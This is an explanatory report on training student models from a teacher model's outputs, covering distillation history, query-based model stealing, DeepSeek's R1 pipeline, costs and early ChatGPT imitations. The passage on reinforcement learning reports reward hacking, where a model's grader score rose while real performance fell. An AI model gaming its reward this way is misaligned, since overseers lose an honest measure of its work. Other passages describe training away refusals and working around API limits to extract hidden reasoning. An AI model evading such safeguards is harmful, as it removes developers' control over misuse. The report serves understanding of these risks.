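# Distillation from model outputs: gaining a capable AI model without its weights

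## What is distillation from outputs, and how does it differ from obtaining weights?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers developed the method to turn large, slow models into small ones that are faster and cheaper to run, and companies that build language models routinely use it on their own products. It also works between companies, at least to some degree. If a developer keeps a model on its own computers and sells only the model's answers, a customer can still save those answers, train a second model on them, and have full control of that second model.

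Developers object when the customer is a competitor. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and improve their own models. Control is at stake as well as money. As long as a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer decides what it does and for whom, can watch its use, and can withdraw it. This control depends on nobody else having the model. Distillation may offer a way around it, and how well that works depends on how much of the model a student can acquire from answers alone.

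### Weights and training

A language model converts text to numbers, runs them through many layers of calculation, and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the calculation affects the next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve the model's predictions. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights and ordinary software to run them has the model.

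The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes training as a series of stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on an enormous collection of text, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of language and fact but has not been trained to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks such as mathematics problems with checkable solutions, and the algorithm rewards good results. Many recent models have also learned to write a long, step-by-step reasoning trace before they give a final answer.

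Building a leading model from scratch in this way costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation is usually done during fine-tuning, so a distiller still needs a base model and avoids only part of that cost, although several developers give their base models away.

### Holding a model and buying its answers

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and provides only the model's answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Customers of a closed model have output access, meaning they can send it prompts and read its answers, either in a chat application or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

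Someone who holds a model's weights can do much more. They can retrain the model, for example to draft legal documents or to work in a language that its developer neglected. They can also remove its safeguards. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, which researchers call refusal, and add filters, monitoring and account bans. A holder can train the refusals away and run the model without the filters. Because the model runs on the holder's own machines, nobody monitors what it does, and nobody can cut the holder off. A hosting site can delete a model from its pages, but copies already downloaded remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out a drawback of this permanence. When a developer fixes a flaw in a closed model, every customer gets the fix at once, but old copies of an open-weight model keep the flaw until their holders update them.

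A customer with output access can do none of this. Some developers do sell fine-tuning as a service, OpenAI for GPT-5 among them, but the altered model stays on the developer's machines and the developer can switch it off. Customers may not even see everything the model writes. OpenAI shows them only a summary of the reasoning trace, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

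Someone who trains a student model on a teacher model's answers has the student's weights, and can do anything with the student that having the weights allows. They don't gain the same control over the teacher, which may be a much better model.

### From compression to imitation

Distillation began as a way to replace slow models with faster ones. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil were working with ensembles, groups of models whose combined predictions are more accurate than any single member's but slow to compute. They had an ensemble label a large amount of data and trained one small neural network to reproduce the labels, a method they called model compression. Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* reports that these small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. Ba and Caruana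 then trained shallow networks to mimic deep ones. Some reached accuracies previously achieved only by deep networks, with no more parameters than the deep networks they mimicked. The small models apparently had enough capacity all along, and they learned better from a teacher's outputs than from the original data.

The name came from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), although the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) describes their method as similar in principle to the one from 2006. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, so that another network with different weights can have the same knowledge. People tend to identify the knowledge with the values of the model's parameters, which makes it hard to see how a model of another shape could have it.

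Their technique draws on more than the teacher's final answer. A network that reads handwritten digits may be nearly certain that an image shows a 2, yet give a probability of one in a million to its being a 3 and one in a billion to its being a 7. For another 2 it may be the other way round. These small numbers record which 2s look like 3s, and a student can learn from them how the teacher generalises. Since they are too close to zero to have much effect in training, Hinton and colleagues flattened the distribution first. The network computes a raw score *z* for each option and turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

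*q<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*),

where *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, so that the unlikely options count for more.

On a standard test of digit recognition, a large network (the teacher) made 67 errors, and a smaller one (the student) made 146 after ordinary training. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the examples they showed the student. After they adjusted one number to correct its general bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits. A teacher's outputs can therefore pass on abilities that the training examples do not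 show, though here the student saw full probabilities and the task was small.

A teacher that classifies digits can give a probability for each of the ten, but the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so nobody can list the teacher's probability for each one. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) worked around this for machine translation. They trained a teacher, had it translate the whole training set, and trained the student on those translations instead of human ones. For each sentence, they used the translation the teacher rated most probable, or the nearest to it that a search could find. They acknowledged that this seemed a poor approximation, since for one pair of languages the chosen translation held on average only 1.3 percent of the teacher's probability. Even so, the best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little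 loss of quality. After they also deleted the less important weights, the student had 13 times fewer parameters than the teacher, with a drop of 0.4 points on BLEU, the usual score for translations.

Kim and Rush had the teacher model's weights and wanted a translation model small enough to run on a phone. But the last step of their method requires only text generated by the teacher, and the developer of a closed model sells such text to every customer.

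By 2016, outsiders could already copy a model by querying it. Around that time, Amazon, Google and other companies let clients build predictive models on rented computers, and some let a model's owner charge others per prediction. For *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set up their own models on two such services and attacked them as a paying stranger would. One target was logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. An attacker who sees the probability can convert it back into the sum, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough. The team copied one Amazon model with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Copying a decision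 tree on the service BigML required a more sophisticated search and took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input the team tried. When a service returned only the answer, copying was still possible but took up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model.

### Taking the weights, recovering parameters, copying behaviour

Someone can copy a large language model's behaviour without recovering its weights, whereas for logistic regression the two are equivalent. Public discussion often confuses copying behaviour, recovering weights and outright theft.

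Someone who steals the weights by breaking into a developer's systems, or gets them from an employee who leaks the file, has the identical model, with all its abilities and flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented such case as of December 2025, but concluded that some data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

Recovering parameters through queries means working out the numbers inside a model from its answers, as Tramèr and his co-authors did with simple models. Researchers have made little progress with production language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a linear transformation, for under 20 dollars in queries. That layer is a relatively small part of the model and has no immediate practical use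 by itself, and they saw no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it.

Distillation trains a different model to behave like the teacher, without obtaining the teacher's weights. The two models may differ in size and design, and their individual weights need not correspond. Success is therefore a matter of degree. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims defined in earlier work on copying models: accuracy, where the copy performs as well as the original in some field, and fidelity, where it gives the same output as the original for every input. A company that wants a good programming assistant needs accuracy in programming, but has no reason to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, manner or views on poetry. The student may pick up some of these anyway and lack other things the company wanted, so calling it a "copy" of the teacher is misleading.

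### What the word covers now, and what the dispute is about

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models, writes in his Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most of what people now call distillation differs from the 2015 technique. That technique trains a model to match a teacher's probabilities, and closed models do not expose enough of them. Lambert prefers the term "synthetic data" for the current practice, in which a developer takes text from a stronger model, usually through an API, and trains its own model to predict that text. Libon and colleagues likewise describe distillation of language models as typically supervised fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote.

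Some APIs were a partial exception because they used to report the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise the probability of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used these two features to reconstruct a model's scores for every token, but their simplest method recovered only four scores per query. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would need about 25,000 queries for one position in a text. Many providers have since restricted these features.

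Distillation now usually means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, even when those outputs are only sampled text. This report uses the word in that looser sense, which includes on-policy distillation, where the student writes the answers and the teacher scores or corrects them.

Few people object to distillation itself. In its statement, Anthropic calls the method widely used and legitimate, and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A distilled model can even be better than the larger model it learned from. Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to distillation from Opus inside the company. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, acknowledge that researchers recognise distillation as a legitimate and useful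 technique, even in their joint advisory against six Chinese companies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

The dispute over distillation is about permission. Developers of closed models forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks these terms or evades these restrictions. The terms are older than the dispute with China, and enforcement has been selective. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that American academics and builders of open models used to worry a good deal about breaching the terms. By late 2024 the worry had died down, and no developer had taken action against the smaller builders.

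## How is a new model trained on a closed model's answers?

To train a student on a closed model's answers, a distiller needs a model to start from, a large set of prompts, and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives one of the fuller public descriptions of the process. It explains how DeepSeek distilled its own open-weight reasoning model, R1, into six smaller students, which it released alongside R1. DeepSeek had the teacher's weights but trained the students on text alone, so a customer of a closed model could follow the same steps with purchased answers, provided that the answers included their reasoning.

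### A base model and a million prompts

DeepSeek fine-tuned open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples each. That is enough text to change how a model works through a problem, but far too little to replace pre-training. A small base model also limits what the student can learn. The research group Epoch AI writes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

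Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that a typical dataset has around a million prompts and that finding them is now often the hardest part. The prompts determine what the student practises. Nearly half of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics problems, and about a quarter were programming tasks. Groups that tried to reproduce R1's students made similar choices, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method suits mathematics and programming much better than fields such as law, because software can check a numerical answer or run a program, but nobody has an automatic test for a good legal memo.

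If the training prompts include questions from a benchmark, the student's score on that benchmark is a poor measure of its ability. DeepSeek took its mathematics prompts from competitions held before 2023 and deleted text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question, but acknowledged that this filter cannot catch paraphrased questions.

### Collecting answers and discarding the wrong ones

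The distiller sends each prompt to the teacher, usually several times. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ, and one may be right where another is wrong. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) collected long reasoning traces from one teacher at a sampling temperature of 1, but used 0.7 with a second teacher because at 1 a noticeable share of its output was nonsense. The paper capped the long traces at 8,192 tokens. Doubling the cap made almost no difference to the teacher's accuracy on a mathematics test and took much longer.

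The next step is rejection sampling, which means keeping only the answers that pass a check. DeepSeek compared mathematics answers with the known results and checked programs with a compiler and test cases. Where no simple rule worked, it gave another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and had it judge whether the new answer was correct. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained, and DeepSeek added 200,000 of other kinds, such as writing and translation.

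Checking only the final result misses wrong arguments that happen to end in the right number. Correct answers also differ in ways that matter for training. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) compares data from three teacher models. AM-Thinking-v1's mathematics answers included many under 1,024 tokens and many over 10,240, while Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote the longest answers on average. The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert reports that the groups behind two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have struggled greatly to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often teaches better.

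### What fine-tuning on text does

Fine-tuning works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target. Hinton and colleagues compared whole probability distributions. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the teacher's probability for option *i* and *q<sub>i</sub>* the student's, both softened by the same temperature *T*. The loss is

*L*<sub>soft</sub> = −*T*² Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* log *q<sub>i</sub>*,

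which is smallest when the two distributions are equal. Softening shrinks the corrections to the student by a factor of about *T*², and the *T*² in front restores them. Where they knew the correct label, Hinton and colleagues added a second term for it, at a temperature of 1 and with a lower weight.

A distiller who has only text cannot compute this sum, because the teacher's probabilities are missing. The usual loss for a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer *y* with tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on is the negative log-probability

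*L*(*y*) = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *q*(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

At each position, the student sees the prompt and the teacher's text so far, and its loss is high if it gave the teacher's next token a low probability. DeepSeek went through its 800,000 examples two or three times in this way. (Epoch AI describes R1's students as trained on the teacher's token probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes only fine-tuning on the examples.)

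The two kinds of training are closer than they look. The standard measure of how far a student's distribution *q* is from a teacher's distribution *p* is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the distributions match. Splitting the logarithm of the fraction in two and rearranging gives

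Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*) [−log *q*(*y*)] = KL(*p*‖*q*) + *H*(*p*), with *H*(*p*) = −Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*).

The left side is the text loss, averaged over answers sampled from the teacher. *H*(*p*), the teacher's entropy, measures how varied the teacher's answers are and does not depend on the student. Changing the student's weights therefore changes the average text loss and the KL divergence by the same amount. With unlimited samples, a student trained on text would receive the same corrections as one trained on all of the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 1.

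Suppose that only three words can follow "The sky is". The teacher gives "blue" a probability of 0.7, "grey" 0.2 and "clear" 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the average text loss is 0.986. The teacher's entropy accounts for 0.802 of it, and the remaining 0.184 is the KL divergence. Training pushes each of the student's raw scores up or down in proportion to the difference between the target and the student's probability:

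| What the student sees | Push on "blue" | Push on "grey" | Push on "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's full probabilities | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The sampled word "blue" (70% of the time) | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| The sampled word "grey" (20%) | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| The sampled word "clear" (10%) | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Average over sampled words | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The first and last rows are the same, but any single sample is a poor guide. A sample of "grey" lowers the student's probability for "blue", which is already too low. In 100 samples, "clear" would appear about 10 times, give or take 3, which gives only a rough estimate of its probability. A possibility to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million probability would appear about once in a million samples. Hinton and colleagues likewise noted that, in their own method, soft targets carry much more information per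 example than single labels and the corrections vary much less.

The noise is worse for long answers. Two samples soon diverge, so the training data rarely contains more than one continuation of the same text, and the student has to average over similar passages in different answers. The equality also assumes that the distiller keeps every sample. Filtering the samples changes the target, because a student trained only on correct answers learns to imitate only the teacher's successful answers.

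### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

One of DeepSeek's training problems is to find the unique positive integer *n* that makes the minimum of a certain sum of square roots an integer. The answer is 12. A student model trained on only the question and "12" has a token or two to learn from, which don't show how to reach the answer. In its reasoning trace, R1 treats each square root as the length of one segment of a path, finds that the minimum is √(*n*⁴ + 289), deduces that *n*⁴ + 289 must be a perfect square, and factorises 289 to find *n*. Each line follows from the earlier ones by a fairly small step. A smaller model has a better chance of learning many such steps than of learning to jump to the answer.

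The trace also shows habits that carry over to other problems, such as stopping to check a result that looks too simple. DeepSeek's models learned these habits through reinforcement learning. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during the training of R1-Zero, R1's predecessor. That run took 101,000 hours of computing on specialised chips (GPUs), while making the text for fine-tuning took 5,000. A distiller with the traces can train a student to imitate the habits instead of waiting for it to discover them.

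OpenAI and Anthropic show customers at most a summary of a model's reasoning. A different model writes Anthropic's summaries, according to *Thinking*, a page of the company's technical documentation. Lambert thinks distillers extract the reasoning by working around the API's intended behaviour, and that without the reasoning the data would be very hard to train on.

### Choosing answers the student can learn from

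Longer and more sophisticated reasoning does not always help a small student. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection*, let the student choose the text it would learn from, a method they call Gen-SSD. The teacher, QwQ-32B, wrote its solution to a mathematics problem in chunks of about 4,000 tokens. It produced 16 versions of the first chunk, and the student, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, computed its perplexity on each:

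PPL = exp(*L*/*n*),

where *L* is the student's loss on the chunk and *n* the number of tokens. Low perplexity means that the student found the text probable. The teacher continued from the version with the lowest perplexity, writing 8 versions of the second chunk and 4 of each later one. The researchers kept a finished solution only if its answer was correct.

A student trained with Gen-SSD averaged 34.9 percent on five mathematics tests, against 29.0 after ordinary distillation. Part of that difference comes from a warm-up, in which the researchers first fine-tuned the student on a few thousand of the teacher's correct traces. Without the warm-up, the student averaged 29.1. The researchers also compared three selection rules under the same conditions, which better measures the effect of selection. The student scored 34.9 with low-perplexity text, 31.3 with text chosen at random and 27.9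 with high-perplexity text.

Low perplexity alone is not enough, though. A student model assigns the highest probability to its own text, but training on its own correct solutions gave only 24.3. The training text also has to contain something new that the student is able to learn.

Gen-SSD needs a teacher that will continue a piece of reasoning the student has selected, and a closed model that hides its reasoning does not allow this. The researchers also tested a simpler version with chunks as long as the longest permitted solution, so that the student in effect chose among complete answers. This still beat ordinary distillation. It only requires a distiller to buy several answers to each prompt, but those answers must still include readable reasoning.

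### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is, as Lambert describes it, the start of a long process. The distiller usually goes on to generate and filter more data, and then to run a great deal of reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes 16 answers to a question, each answer *i* gets a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and its advantage is

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

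where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. If 4 answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the first kind more probable and the second less.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from the question. Imitation helps because it can train a student until it sometimes succeeds. A strong base model may not need that help. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a large base model that already solved 15.6 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition.

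Reinforcement learning requires problems whose solutions can be checked reliably and, for agents, simulated environments to act in. Epoch AI expects developers who distil will still have to build these and do the training themselves. A closed model can help with some of this work too.

The closed model can write tasks, or the tests that go with them. DeepSeek gave a model a programming problem and asked it for small programs that generate difficult inputs, large enough to make a slow solution exceed its time limit. DeepSeek then discarded invalid tests and kept those that exposed faulty solutions. The student benefits from the model's answers without being trained on them directly.

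A teacher model can also grade the new model's answers. For questions without a checkable answer, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order. It then used the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train a reward model, which scores new answers. Such graders are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores without doing the task better. DeepSeek found that the reward rose while performance on programming contests fell, and it used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

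Grading every answer with a closed model during reinforcement learning would also be expensive. R1-Zero's training used more than 5 million answers, at 512 per step for 10,400 steps. Lambert calls graders in reinforcement learning messy and says that Chinese developers cannot afford to use the strongest models as graders.

### A teacher that gives advice

A student trained only on the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, it gets this practice because the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. In the notation above, the feedback for a token *y* is log *p*(*y*) − log *q*(*y*). A student that writes "The sky is blue" gets +0.56 for the last word, because the teacher gives "blue" a higher probability than the student does. "Grey" would get −0.69, because the teacher gives it a lower probability. On average, training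 on this feedback reduces the reverse KL divergence, KL(*q*‖*p*), which weights each answer by how often the student gives it. The method needs the teacher's probabilities, so it does not work with a model that returns only text.

Several groups have found substitutes that need only text. One approach trains a second model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and rewards the student for passing as the teacher. Another rewards the student for choosing the same action as the teacher. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) let the student ask a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for advice at any point. The student wrote questions in its own words, and the stronger model replied in text but never acted. The students had 4 and 9 billion parameters and worked on long tasks such as programming, shopping and building web pages.

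The second part of the method trains the student to work without the adviser, so that it doesn't come to depend on advice. The researchers saved the full record of each task that the student completed after asking for help, then had the student try the same task again without the adviser. For each token in the new attempt, they computed the probability the student gave it, once normally and once with the saved record in its context. The student got positive feedback for tokens that the record made more probable and negative feedback for tokens that it made less probable. The student with the record thus takes the place of the teacher, whose probabilities are unavailable. The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning at the same time.

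Luo and colleagues tested the smaller student on 640 tasks without the adviser:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with an adviser, no distillation | 47.5 |
| Best of five earlier text-only methods | 51.2 |
| Reinforcement learning without an adviser | 54.2 |
| Reinforcement learning plus imitation of the advised successes | 55.4 |
| Full method | 59.8 |
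| The adviser itself | 80.7 |

The full method closed about two fifths of the gap between the student and the adviser. Reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher, achieved most of that gain, reaching 54.2, and the earlier text-only methods scored lower. Scoring the student's own attempts beat training it to imitate the actions it had taken after receiving advice by 4.4 points. The experiment did not test the usual method of fine-tuning on complete answers written by the teacher, so it does not show that advice works better than that method.

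The content of the advice did matter. The score fell to 56.9 when the researchers deleted the replies from the saved records, and to 54.6 when they swapped in replies from other tasks. The student also improved by about 5 points on each of two outside programming benchmarks. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for students larger than 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

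### What the answers cost

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, or 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each. For MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses, it arrives at 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists output at $40 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model, and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $50. At these prices, the tokens would cost:

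| Teacher | 4 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $80,000 | $2 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $160,000 | $4 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $200,000 | $5 million |

Anthropic charges half price for bulk requests whose answers can wait. Even the highest figure is small next to the cost of building a leading model. DeepSeek used its own model to make its fine-tuning data and spent about $10,000 on the computing.

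These sums leave out several costs. Customers also pay for the tokens they send, which add up when an agent resends its long history to the model at every step. They pay for answers they later discard, so if half are wrong, the cost of the usable ones doubles. Hidden reasoning may be the largest omission. Anthropic bills it at the output price even though the customer never receives it, so 4 billion billed tokens yield fewer than 4 billion tokens of training data. If a model wrote nine hidden tokens for every visible one, 4 billion visible tokens from Fable 5.2 would cost $1.6 million and would still lack the reasoning that makes R1's data valuable.

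The distiller must also pay for prompts, tests, staff, training and, if the developer does not sell to it, a way to get access. The training runs that produced R1-Zero and R1 took 142,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $284,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, and they started from a base model DeepSeek had already built.

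## What did the first imitations of ChatGPT gain?

In the spring of 2023, several university groups spent a few hundred dollars each on training small models to answer like OpenAI's. They reported results close to ChatGPT's, and many people in the industry began to expect closed models to lose their advantage soon. More careful tests showed that the small models had learned to follow instructions and imitate ChatGPT's style, but had gained only a small part of its knowledge and skill.

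### A model that wrote its own exercises

A base model asked to write an email may ramble or repeat itself instead. OpenAI had trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, using human-written labels and private data from its users, neither of which outsiders had. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) worked around this by having GPT-3 write the training examples itself.

Self-Instruct started with 175 handwritten tasks and showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time as examples. GPT-3 wrote new instructions with inputs and answers, and these tasks joined the pool that supplied the next examples. A filter dropped any instruction that closely resembled an existing one. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the resulting 52,000 instructions raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's own early instruction-following version of GPT-3 scored 40.8.

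One of the researchers checked 200 of the exercises and found only 58 percent of the answers acceptable. GPT-3 had also written the exercises itself, so training on them could hardly have given it new knowledge. It could evidently do much of the work already, and mainly had to learn to treat a prompt as a request, answer it and stop.

The team then replaced GPT-3's answers with answers from text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, and the student did 10 percent better. This variation was distillation, and other groups soon built on it.

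### Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala

Early in 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and a university could afford to fine-tune the smaller ones. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford started from the 175 tasks in *Self-Instruct* and had text-davinci-003 write 52,000 new instructions with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on them took three hours and cost less than $100.

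Five of the students then compared Alpaca's answers with the teacher's, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The group acknowledged that this test was limited, and noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. For instance, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city has not been the capital since 1974. The group allowed only academic use of Alpaca, partly because of OpenAI's ban on competing models.

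LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), by students and professors at Berkeley and four other universities, followed two and a half weeks later. They fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training the version with 13 billion parameters cost about $300. They then had GPT-4 compare Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions and give each answer up to 10 points. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS based its headline, "90%* ChatGPT Quality", on this ratio and added a footnote that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

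A score of 92 percent on this scale can still leave a large difference between two models. The original LLaMA often failed to follow instructions at all, yet it scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, or 74 percent by the same calculation.

Researchers at Berkeley released *Koala*, a third imitation built on LLaMA, in April. In May, its seven creators and one more colleague published the best-known critique of the whole approach.

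### What the judges rewarded

Anyone comparing two answers can see at once which is longer and tidier, but checking the facts takes work. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions with deliberate faults, then asked crowd workers, experts and two language models to choose between pairs of answers. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Among crowd workers, 100-word answers with several major factual errors earned a rating of 1025, while correct answers half as long earned 970. That difference means the long, wrong answer would win about 58 percent of the time. One such answer recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

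GPT-4 punished major errors much more heavily. It still rated long answers with several minor errors above short, correct ones, by 1206 to 1096.

A confident tone also hides mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then had crowd workers mark the errors without seeing this instruction. The researchers also carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers.

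Another weakness of Vicuna's own evaluation was that GPT-4's verdict could depend on the order of the answers. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated the evaluation with the answers in both orders. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to ChatGPT on 51.3 percent of the questions when Vicuna's answer came first, and on 23.8 percent when it came second. Against Alpaca, Vicuna won on 92.5 percent of the questions in either order. So the order matters mainly when a judge sees little difference between the answers, as with Vicuna and ChatGPT.

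The Vicuna team also examined its judge, GPT-4, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 85 percent of comparisons where neither called a tie, slightly more than the experts agreed with one another. GPT-4 is therefore a fair substitute for human preference, which is itself an unreliable measure of capability. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with mathematics questions, sometimes to a problem it could solve by itself.

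The same paper shows that large differences between models may not show up in such judges' scores. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna on 3,000 selected conversations, and GPT-4 gave its answers an average of 5.95 out of 10, almost the same as the 6.00 for the version trained on the full data. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the first version scored 37.3 and the second 47.1, compared with 35.2 for LLaMA before any fine-tuning.

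### *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), a critique from the Koala group, used both kinds of evaluation together. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 300,000 to 150 million tokens. Their broad dataset held about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. Other people had already put all of this online, so the team could imitate ChatGPT broadly without prompting it.

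About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The prompts left out programming, which crowd workers cannot judge reliably. The workers rated about 70 percent of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Adding more data soon stopped improving the ratings, but students built on larger base models were rated higher.

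The benchmark results were much less favorable. Broad imitation did not raise the base model's scores on MMLU, Natural Questions (a set of factual questions) or a programming test, and sometimes lowered them. More data did not help, but larger base models scored steadily higher.

Narrow imitation worked better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the manner of Natural Questions, starting from ten examples, and trained LLaMA on those alone. These are the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT got 31:

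| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual answers | 22 | 27 |

The narrow training used less than a tenth as many examples and closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. Part of the contrast may come from answer format. Because the test accepts only an exact match, it favours a model trained to reply in a few words over one trained to reply in paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training conflicts with tests of this kind. Still, a distiller who wants one skill seems to do much better with answers that exercise it than with a broad sample of chat.

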